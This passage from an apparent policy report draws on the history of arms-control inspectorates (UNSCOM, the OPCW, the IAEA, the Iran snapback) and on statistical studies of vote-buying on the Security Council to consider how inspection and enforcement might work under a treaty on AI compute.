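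The evidence for this operation is strong but incomplete. The CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to confirm it, though they stopped repeating their earlier flat denials. Ekeus at first thought the story could not be true, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have found the antennas. By April he was telling Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler said only that it would have been wrong if it had happened. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the relay operation differed from the scanner programme in that it went on without UNSCOM's knowledge and gathered information unrelated to UNSCOM's task.

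### What rests on Scott Ritter's word

Ritter resigned in August 1998 and became the best-known critic of American involvement in UNSCOM. American officials confirmed part of his account, including the takeover of the scanner programme in March 1998. Ritter also said that Washington had pressured Britain and Israel into withdrawing, that Butler had approved the change, and that UNSCOM had received no briefings from the new system by the time he left. Butler called the claim that he had handed the work to the Americans "completely false". The claim about briefings may reflect Ritter's own loss of access, since American officials said they had cut off only him, citing his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had passed secrets to Israel.

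Ritter also told Vest and Madsen (1999, *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*) that only foreigners with American security clearances could operate the new equipment, and that Britain pulled its people out when Washington would not say how it would use the data. He said an Australian specialist sent to Baghdad in July 1998 had told him in confidence that the operation was collecting a huge volume of material and did not look like UNSCOM's work. If Ritter remembered this correctly, the borrowed specialist had recognised the problem within weeks. However, no second witness supports his account of the conversation, and Vest and Madsen note that newspapers disagreed about which agencies had taken part and how.

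Other allegations are weaker still. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* cites a New York Times report on Ritter's forthcoming book, in which he wrote that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. The Times said he did not prove all his claims. Ritter also believed that American planners used his team's findings to choose bombing targets in December 1998. Butler strongly doubted this because the United States had many other sources. David Kay, who had led early inspections, accepted that working with intelligence agencies was "a bargain with the devil", but did not think events had happened as Ritter described.

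### What the disclosures cost

Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the last inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes. The spying stories did not drive them out, but made it harder to send them back. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* said the stories might have fatally damaged UNSCOM's credibility, which was already under attack. Russia wanted the commission abolished. Kay thought Iraq's obstruction had done the real damage, and the order of events gives his view some support. But Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, and now it could point to American officials who admitted keeping some of the intelligence.

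Oversight from New York had been weak. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had no operational authority over UNSCOM, which answered to the Security Council, as his spokesman reminded reporters in a briefing summarised by the United Nations (1999). Annan asked Butler about the rumours when he heard them, and Butler denied them, but that check could not work if Butler did not know the truth. At a press conference on 2 March, transcribed by the United Nations (1999), Annan said that such allegations would make future disarmament efforts difficult if governments believed them. He also noted that the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, had not taken the matter up.

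The Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. Its organisational plan of April 2000 (United Nations, 2000) made most staff UN employees, who were paid by the UN and legally barred from taking instructions from governments. Experts paid by their governments could serve only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. These rules addressed staff loyalty more than equipment. The change also meant losing staff, as about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left. Iraq meanwhile dismantled the cameras. The CIA reported in August 2000 that it was difficult to assess Iraq's weapons programmes accurately without access on the ground, but it still thought that Iraq might be hiding up to 6,000 chemical weapons.

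### War before the inspectors had finished

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, which the IAEA had taken about a month to establish. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, said the remaining disarmament work would take months. The United States, Britain and their partners invaded on 20 March.

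After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of weapons investigators, searched the country. Duelfer, formerly the deputy at UNSCOM, led it when it published its main report in autumn 2004. The group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, apart from old munitions, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. An American presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose story reached several governments, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

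The states with armies controlled the decision to enforce in this case, so nobody needed to capture the inspectors. The inspectors corrected the Niger error before the war, but this made no difference. Critics still dispute how far leaders were mistaken and how far they exaggerated, but either way the missing safeguard was a practical means of making a powerful state wait for the inspectors' findings.

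### Removing the director of an inspectorate

A year before the invasion, the United States had forced out the head of another inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the treaty banning those weapons. Member states had unanimously re-elected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, in 2000 for a term running to 2005. In early 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and asked for his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war. American officials denied this.

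The United States paid about 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, so governments risked the organisation's finances if they kept a director it rejected. On 22 April 2002 a special conference of member states removed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the 98 states that took part voted to remove him, but abstentions did not count towards the required two-thirds majority. The result does not show how many states voted from conviction and how many from fear of losing the money.

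Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003, nearly 15 months after the vote, the tribunal set the dismissal aside. It held that the independence of international civil servants protects the organisations as well as the staff, and that member states could not end a fixed term early without a fair procedure before an impartial body. It awarded Bustani his lost pay and 50,000 euros in moral damages. By then his successor had been in office for a year and the war in Iraq had begun.

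Governments publicly put pressure on Bustani's tenure as director, so the pressure was easy to detect. A court could rule in his favour, but no court could suspend his dismissal while it considered the case. A fixed term gives an inspector little independence if governments can end it early and pay compensation afterwards.

### An attempted hack from a hotel car park

In 2018 the OPCW was analysing the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury, and was about to investigate a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The Dutch defence ministry said at a press conference on 4 October that four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had landed in Amsterdam on 10 April with diplomatic passports. They had hired a car and parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW, with equipment in the boot for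 breaking into wireless networks and an antenna pointed at the building.

Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped the officers on 13 April, three days after they landed, and put them on a flight home. Russia blamed the accusations on Western "spy mania" and said the men had been on a routine trip. The equipment the Dutch showed in photographs makes that hard to believe. The Dutch account shows that the officers tried to enter the network, but not whether they wanted to read the inspectors' findings, alter them or discover who had made them.

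This time the officers targeted the inspectorate's information, and the host country stopped them. The defence succeeded because the Netherlands had a capable intelligence service and wanted to protect the OPCW. An inspectorate would need its own means of detection if its host were the attacker or friendly with the attacker. If the officers had altered any data, the OPCW would also have needed independent copies to show what had changed. The OPCW already has some protection of this kind because it sends samples to more than one laboratory.

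### Threats against the IAEA

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board declared that Iran had breached its obligations to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, of writing a biased report that gave the attackers a pretext. They also claimed that captured Israeli documents showed him working with Israel. *Kayhan*, a hard-line Iranian newspaper, called for his trial and execution as an Israeli spy. Iran's ambassador to the UN denied that his government was threatening Grossi.

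Grossi replied that nobody could believe a war had started because of an IAEA report, and that the report contained little new information. During the fighting, he had said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iranian officials then asked why he had not said so more clearly before the attack. The dispute is about whether the agency's findings were correct and also about how governments used them, which accurate measurement would not settle.

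Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation, which took effect on 2 July, and the IAEA withdrew its remaining inspectors two days later. Some inspections resumed in August, but not at the bombed sites. As a result, the agency lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Threats had put pressure on the agency's director, but Iran damaged the inspections mainly by refusing entry, which left inspectors unable to keep a continuous record.

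Whether or not Iran's spying claims are true, UNSCOM's history makes them harder to dismiss, as Annan had feared. To answer such claims, an inspectorate needs records of who received its confidential data, and outsiders need to be able to examine those records without seeing the data itself.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These cases show that each kind of attack is possible, but not how often it happens, because we know about them because something went wrong. The IAEA alone carries out thousands of field checks a year, and most leave no public trace. Histories are also unlikely to mention a director who quietly resisted a threat.

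Successful secret operations against inspectorates may never come to light. The three infiltration attempts described here (the interpreter, the camera relays and the OPCW hack) would imply about six in all if outsiders eventually uncover half of such attempts, and about sixty if they uncover one in twenty. The record does not show which figure is closer.

The known cases do not fairly show which states use inspectors as spies most. American officials talked to American reporters, who published what they learned, but there are no comparable leaks from France or Russia. Vest and Madsen assert that both countries also used UNSCOM inspectors as spies, but give no details.

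Rubin argued in 1999 that UNSCOM set no precedent for agreements that states join voluntarily, because the Security Council had imposed it on a defeated country. Tucker, writing before the disclosures, expected inspectors under ordinary treaties to face similar obstruction. Whether an agreement is imposed or voluntary affects how hard the inspected state resists, but it matters much less for infiltration, since the supplier of a relay station can hide an antenna in it either way.

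## Who could start and stop enforcement under arms control agreements

Most arms control agreements leave enforcement to governments, so they need rules on who can start it, who can stop it, and what happens if governments disagree. Negotiators have argued over these rules since 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

### Owning the plants instead of inspecting them

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, asked five consultants how an international body could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to the report, the consultants first tried to design an inspection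 system but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail.

Most of the steps in making reactor fuel are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with its uranium. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. The consultants also expected governments to threaten, bribe or coerce inspectors, or to be accused of it, and thought such incidents "could not be avoided".

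The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to produce bomb material. Countries could still operate research reactors under licence. Any government that mined uranium for itself would be in breach, and nobody would have to prove its intent. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state to let inspectors in.

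The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country around them, and the consultants thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants within their own borders. A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. Other states could respond alone or together without waiting for a vote, so no single state could block the response. If the arrangement collapsed, countries would be roughly balanced, with none having a large head start.

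This protection would also bring every country that hosted a plant closer to having a bomb, and the balance would take years to build. Until then the existing plants would stay in the United States. The consultants assured their government that a breakdown in this period would leave it "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", a prospect the Soviet Union had little reason to find reassuring.

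A treaty on AI could similarly have international staff run the largest computing clusters in several countries. But a seizure would give much less warning than it would at a uranium plant, because a government might start a training run on a working cluster within days, without the further step of making a bomb.

### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) kept the proposal for international ownership and added penalties, to be fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or wilfully interfering with its work.

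Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed. Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic weapons, because he thought a violation would leave little time for debate. He estimated that a country could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

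Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. He wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks first, according to a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow (Smith, 1946). On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan at a closed meeting. The plan's control body would decide by majority vote outside the Security Council's authority, and Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) notes that the United States clearly had the majority.

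The commission's vote gives this objection some support. On 31 December 1946 ten of its 12 members backed the plan, and the other two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. If seven votes had been enough to punish a violation, the Soviet Union would have needed four more members besides Poland to block the punishment.

However, the Baruch Plan might have failed even with a concession on the veto. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the Soviet abstention both to the plan's failure to prohibit the bomb and to Moscow's unwillingness to give up its veto. The Soviet papers collected in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. The Soviet Union was already working on its own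 bomb, which it tested in 1949.

Baruch's clause might also have achieved little. Delegates privately called it "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. A majority could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but serious punishment would probably have meant war, and a vote would not have persuaded unwilling governments to fight. The clause would have mattered more for small countries with a powerful protector.

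### The veto, and an inspectorate without one

The Security Council has 15 members. Sanctions and military action need nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. One permanent member or any seven members can therefore block them. The nine-vote threshold means elected members can cast deciding votes, which gives richer states a reason to offer them aid. Only procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting, are exempt from the veto.

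The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not in votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against itself, as state C could under the 5-of-5 rule.

When the UN Security Council is deadlocked, it cannot impose new sanctions, and existing sanctions with no end date stay in force. One permanent member can therefore keep such sanctions in place by vetoing any resolution to lift them, which lawyers call a reverse veto. The United States and Britain could do this with the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s.

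The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, and none has a veto. If the Board finds that a state has broken its nuclear safeguards obligations, it reports the matter to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. A referral needs only a simple majority of those voting, so a powerful state cannot block one by itself. In 2011 the Board referred Syria by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. But the Board cannot impose sanctions, and the Security Council took no action on the referral because Russia and China opposed doing so.

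The Board can also be slow. In September 2026 it referred Iran for the first time in 20 years, 15 months after declaring it in breach. A day after the vote, Russia and China were resisting efforts to revive the Council committee that should have been overseeing sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The 2006 referral led to sanctions within a year because the permanent members agreed. The Council imposed them unanimously in resolution 1737.

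### An inspection that goes ahead unless members stop it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses the opposite default for challenge inspections, its most intrusive check. Any member state can demand one at any site in another member state by sending a request to the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it requires three quarters of all council members, or 31 states, to judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

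Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may vote. If both sit on the Executive Council, 39 members can vote and 31 must still agree to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine refuse. The accused state could not stop it by bribing or threatening only a few members.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, reverses this rule. An inspection needs approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, so 22 members can prevent one by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Both treaties address suspected breaches at a particular place, but doubt or pressure among members makes an inspection harder to start under the test-ban treaty and harder to stop under the other.

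No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years. To investigate alleged chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW instead used fact-finding missions that Syria had accepted. A government may hold back because a request could expose its intelligence sources or invite a retaliatory demand. It would also look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, which could happen even if the inspected state had broken the rules. That state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site's perimeter, about five days in all. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site during this time. A developer could stop a training run and delete its records in much less than five days.

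The convention also lets the inspected state cover equipment and remove sensitive papers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways. After UNSCOM, governments have good reason to want that right. But the right makes an inconclusive result more likely, which gives states another reason not to request an inspection.

The lack of requests might mean that the threat of inspection deters violations or, equally, that states find the procedure too burdensome to use. The record therefore shows only that a low legal barrier did not lead to frequent or abusive requests.

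### How the Iran snapback turned the veto round

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. In return, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. The negotiators had to deal with the possibility that Iran would break its promises after the UN sanctions had been lifted, and that Russia or China would then veto their return.

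The Security Council's answer was a procedure called "snapback", set out in resolution 2231. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). It works as follows:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. It does not need a finding from the IAEA or anyone else's consent.
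2. Within 30 days the Council must vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. The draft needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the provisions of six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The state that gave the notice can prevent this by reporting that the problem is resolved.

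Under snapback, the Security Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, never on whether to restore the sanctions. Britain, France or the United States could therefore bring back the old sanctions on Iran by vetoing the relief. Russia could not veto their return, as it could have vetoed new sanctions under the normal rule.

The same design lets a single party act for bad reasons. One participant can start the process, as under the 1-of-5 rule, but stopping it requires nine votes in the Council and no permanent member voting against. The 30 days allow time for a settlement, but no one is responsible for checking whether the complaint is true.

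Resolution 2231 also had an expiry date, 18 October 2025. If nobody had used snapback by then, the resolution and the old sanctions would end, and the Council would close its file on Iran's nuclear programme. Inaction therefore favoured Iran at the expiry date, but favoured sanctions once snapback had begun. The negotiators set a similar default for nuclear trade with Iran. A commission of the deal's participants reviewed each proposed sale, and its recommendation counted as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. The Council also declared that the deal's provisions should not set precedents for other states. Its members accepted unusual terms for Iran, but they might not accept the same terms for themselves.

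### What happened when states used it

The United States was the first to try to use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. It had left the nuclear deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it claimed that it could still start snapback because Security Council resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, the Council's president took no action, and most governments did not treat the sanctions as restored. One state could start snapback alone, but other states still had to accept that it had the right to do so.

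Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. If they had waited until after mid-September, the 30 days would have run past the expiry date. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the draft to continue sanctions relief, and the Council voted on 19 September. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported it, according to Mishra (2025) in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. Nine members voted against, and two abstained.

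The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) noted that Iran and the Europeans still had eight days to agree on a delay, but they did not. Russia and China proposed extending the deal and resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that the Council rejected this on 26 September, with the same countries on each side. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September (midnight GMT).

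Both drafts fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so no veto decided either vote. Snapback still made the difference, because without it Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions even if all nine states that opposed relief had voted for them, giving them just the nine votes required.

### Why Russia and China say the sanctions never returned

Russia and China argue that the Europeans had no right to start the process. At the meeting of 19 September, summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Russia's representative called Britain, France and Germany "chronic violators" and said they had lost the right to complain about Iran by failing to meet their own obligations under the deal. Both countries also blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal and said the Europeans had not first completed the deal's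 dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020, and France denied ever violating the deal.

The resolution's wording favours the Europeans. A participant has to notify the Council of something it "believes" to be a serious failure, and the Council only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure. The Russian argument rests on the broader legal principle that a party which does not keep an agreement cannot claim its benefits. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about how far that principle applies here, and the resolution names no court or official to decide. None of the deal's procedures for resolving disagreements, which Russia's ambassador praised in 2015 as "reliable filters", could settle whether a notice was valid.

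Because of the expiry clause, whether the sanctions still apply depends on whether the notice was valid. If it was valid, the sanctions came back three weeks before resolution 2231 was due to end and have no end date of their own. If it was invalid, the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended with it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, holds that the Council's work on the issue ended that day, according to Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*.

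In March 2026 Russia and China tried to prevent a Council meeting on the subject. They could not veto it because the question was procedural, and the Council voted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, to hold the meeting. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* gives both sides' arguments.

Russia and China had more success in obstructing the bodies that make sanctions work. Restoring the sanctions also revived a Council committee and a panel of experts to monitor compliance, but members could not agree on a chair for the committee. Pakistan's delegate said the dispute was also delaying the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees. In April, Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On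 17 September they vetoed an American draft, supported by 11 members, that would have extended the panel's mandate for another year.

The panel had never begun work. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions one possible replacement, a monitoring team of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, like the one formed after a Russian veto ended the panel on North Korea in March 2024. Such a team could publish evidence, but Iran and its partners could easily dismiss it as partisan.

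Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member, while Russia and China act as if the sanctions do not exist. Snapback allowed the sanctions to be restored without agreement, but monitoring them still requires agreement. An AI agreement that made restrictions return automatically would have the same weakness if its inspectors needed a new mandate every year. The problem would be worse if the chips could run only under rules that expire, because a dispute over who may renew the rules could stop the chips from working.

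The table compares these arrangements. "Stop" means preventing enforcement from going ahead once a state or an inspectorate has asked for it.

| Arrangement | Who can start enforcement | Who can stop it | If nobody agrees | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal plan, response to a seizure | Any state, alone or with others | No single state | Each state can take over the plants on its own soil | Use by one party alone, then an arms race |
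| Baruch Plan | A majority of the control body | Enough members to deny a majority | No punishment | Domination by a majority |
| Security Council sanctions | Nine of 15 members, with no permanent member against | One permanent member, or any seven members | No new sanctions, but old ones without an end date continue | Paralysis |
| IAEA referral | A majority of the governors who vote | Half of the governors who vote | No referral | Domination by a majority on the Board, then paralysis in the Council |
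| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | One member state | 31 of 41 Executive Council members, within 12 hours | The inspection goes ahead | Use by one party alone, though no state is known to have tried |
| Test-ban inspection (not in force) | One state requests it and 30 of 51 council members approve | 22 council members | No inspection | Paralysis |
| Iran snapback | One participant in the deal | Nine of 15 Council members, with no permanent member against | Sanctions return | Use by one party alone, and disputes over who counts as a party |
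| Yearly mandate for a sanctions panel | Nine of 15 Council members, with no permanent member against | One permanent member, or any seven members | Monitoring ends while the sanctions continue | Paralysis |

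## Statistical studies of pressure on states that hold deciding votes

Even when all five permanent members of the Security Council agree on sanctions, they need the votes of at least four of the ten elected members. The General Assembly elects five of those ten each year for two-year terms, and a departing member cannot stand again immediately. Because countries regularly gain and lose a vote, economists can check whether they receive more money while they have one.

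### Aid to the same country on and off the Council

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, studied developing countries, using figures for American economic and military aid from 1946 to 2001 and for UN development aid from 1960 to 2001. Simply comparing members with non-members would mislead, because regional powers such as Brazil win seats more often than countries such as Laos and may attract more aid anyway. They therefore compared each country with itself, on and off the Council. In simplified form, their equation is:

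ln(aid) = country effect + year effect + regional trend + b × seat

"Seat" is 1 in a year when the country sits on the Council and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes whatever stays constant about a country, and the year effect removes changes in aid that affect all countries. For American aid, b was 0.466, which means an estimated rise of e^0.466 − 1, or 59 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 150 per cent. For UN aid, the estimated rise was 8 per cent, with an interval from a fall of 9 per cent to a rise of 28 per cent.

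A Security Council vote should be worth more when the Council has something important to decide. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years into three groups of roughly equal size by the number of New York Times articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council.

| Years on the Council | Change in US aid | Change in UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| All years | +59% | +8% |
| Least news coverage | −8% | −10% |
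| Moderate coverage | +54% | −6% |
| Most coverage | +169% | +53% |

Only the two figures in the bottom row differ from zero at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They are also the hardest to attribute to other causes. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so Cameroon and Angola could not have known when they began campaigning that the United States would seek votes for the invasion of Iraq during their terms.

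The timing of the aid supports the same reading. American aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the seat. It rose by about half in the election year and the first year of the term, roughly doubled in the second year, and then fell almost to its old level. Some of the extra aid should have lasted if the seat had merely drawn attention to a poor country's needs.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In roughly one case in six, a country received no American aid that year. The main calculation treats these zeros as one dollar, so even a small first grant counts as an enormous proportional rise. When Kuziemko and Werker left the zeros out, the increase in important years fell from about 170 per cent to 40 per cent. Aid in quiet years was then 41 per cent below the country's usual level, which vote-buying does not obviously explain.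 Their main estimate is that a seat brought about $16 million a year in extra American aid, or $45 million in an important year, at 1996 prices.

Most of the rise in UN aid seems to have come through the children's fund, UNICEF, whose payments to Council members increased by 63 per cent in important years. The nationality of senior staff may not explain this increase. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, but an American also ran the UN Development Programme until 2000, and its payments showed no statistically significant rise. Donors can earmark their contributions to UN agencies for particular projects, so the United States could have directed its own money through UNICEF without help from the agency's head.

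### IMF programmes and World Bank projects

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, looked for a similar pattern at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty. The United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain together controlled nearly 40 per cent of its votes. The study covers 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries took part in IMF programmes in 34 per cent of the years they spent on the UN Security Council and 28 per cent of other years. Comparing each country's years on the Council with its own other years reduced the difference to 4.2 percentage points.

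IMF loans come with conditions, such as cutting a budget deficit. In 206 agreements from 1997 to 2003, UN Security Council members had to accept an average of 17 conditions, compared with 21 for other countries. This result is tentative, because the agreements came from only 38 countries and few of those served on the Council. Members' loans were no larger. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found much the same at the World Bank, which finances development. In data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, Council members received more projects but not bigger loans.

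Unlike American aid, IMF lending to Security Council members did not increase more in important years, and only the first year of a term had a statistically significant effect. Dreher and colleagues suggest that the IMF's main shareholders want a new member to owe them a favor before any difficult vote. They admit that the data do not show who initiates the loans. A government that has just won a seat may ask for one because it expects approval.

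### Following the votes themselves

These studies recorded which states sat on the Council but not how they voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, collected 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015, including proposals that failed. For each year, they separated elected members that always voted with the United States from those that departed from its position at least once.

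American aid to the consistent supporters rose by 42 per cent, and their IMF and World Bank loans each rose by 51 per cent. Members that dissented even once saw no statistically significant change in any of the three. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for American aid and IMF loans, but not for World Bank loans. Two development banks where the United States has less influence, one of them the Islamic Development Bank, did not lend more to countries that supported the United States. This makes it less likely that Council members were borrowing more from all lenders.

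The same data also allow a partial check on the 2006 estimate of a 59 per cent rise in American aid. When Dreher and colleagues ignored votes and looked only at membership, they found a rise of 18 per cent, significant only at the 10 per cent level. Their figures start in 1960 and leave out military aid, so the two studies do not measure quite the same thing, but 59 per cent still looks high as an average.

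The source of the extra money depended on the country's relations with the United States. Countries that already received American aid got more of it when they voted with the United States, but no significant increase in IMF or World Bank loans. Countries that had not been receiving American aid showed the opposite pattern, with IMF loans rising by more than 200 per cent and World Bank loans by more than 150 per cent. Dreher and colleagues think the American government uses the two institutions to hide favours that Congress or voters would dislike. The pattern fits that explanation, although loan figures don't record what officials said to one another.

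### From a payment to a changed vote

Suppose eight of the ten elected members would support a resolution anyway, one would support it only if paid, and one would refuse regardless. A donor that cannot tell the supporters apart might reward all nine. The statistics would then show money going to every member that voted yes and none to the member that voted no, although the money had changed only one vote. They would look the same if it had changed none. A new government that is friendlier to Washington might also vote with it and receive more aid, even if the aid did not affect its votes. Dreher and colleagues reduce the problem of changing governments by accounting for each country's General Assembly votes the year before, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

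Kuziemko and Werker did not try to test whether aid changed votes. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, and sponsors usually know the likely result before they call a vote. If they expect to lose, they may drop the proposal, as the sponsors of the 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq did. Extra aid during a term is therefore good evidence that outsiders value the vote, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a member can be bought. The 0.1 chance of capture used earlier for each keyholder remains an illustration.

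An elected member of the Security Council rarely decides the outcome, so it is odd that donors pay for these votes. The Shapley-Shubik index measures voting power by taking every order in which members could join a coalition and counting how often each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Barry O'Neill's calculation, which both early studies cite, gives each permanent member 19.6 per cent of the power and each elected member less than 0.2 per cent. Donors may want spare votes in case someone defects, and may also want unanimity because it makes military action look more legitimate at home and abroad.

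By the same index, each of five equal keyholders has 20 per cent of the voting power, about as much as a permanent member of the Security Council. Under majority voting, each of the 35 governors of the IAEA would have just under 3 per cent. If elected Council members attract payments with so little formal power, governors and keyholders could attract them too. But none of these studies covers the IAEA's Board, and payments made to buy legitimacy do not necessarily rise with voting power. A developer that had spent a billion dollars on a training run could also match the $45 million premium for an important year with less than 5 per cent of that sum.

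### Terms, secrecy and disclosure

All this evidence comes from two-year terms, so it cannot show how much pressure longer terms would attract. It does show that the extra money largely stops when the term ends, so an outsider who wants lasting influence has to keep approaching new governments. Influencing ten seats for ten years would involve 50 terms of office if each lasts two years, but only ten if each lasts ten. If the outsider made one approach per term, each with an independent 2 per cent risk of exposure, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 64 per cent with two-year terms and 18 per cent with ten-year terms.

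Rotation helps less against an attacker that needs only one decision, because it can wait until enough seats belong to states that depend on it. Frequent turnover gives it more chances. A member that must leave after two years may also care less about its reputation on the Council. Aid rose as early as the election year, even though elections take place only about three months before the term begins, so a short gap between selection and service offers little protection.

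The Council votes in public, which lets a donor reward only those who did as it wished. A secret ballot would make that harder, but how much harder depends on the number of signatures an order needs. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a briber who wanted an order issued would know from a valid order that all five keyholders had signed. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the briber would know only that at least three had signed, but could still offer every keyholder a payment that depends on the result. Secrecy would also hide a bribed keyholder's choice from everyone else. Since the studies compare public votes only with other public votes, they do not show whether secrecy would do more to hinder bribery or to conceal it.

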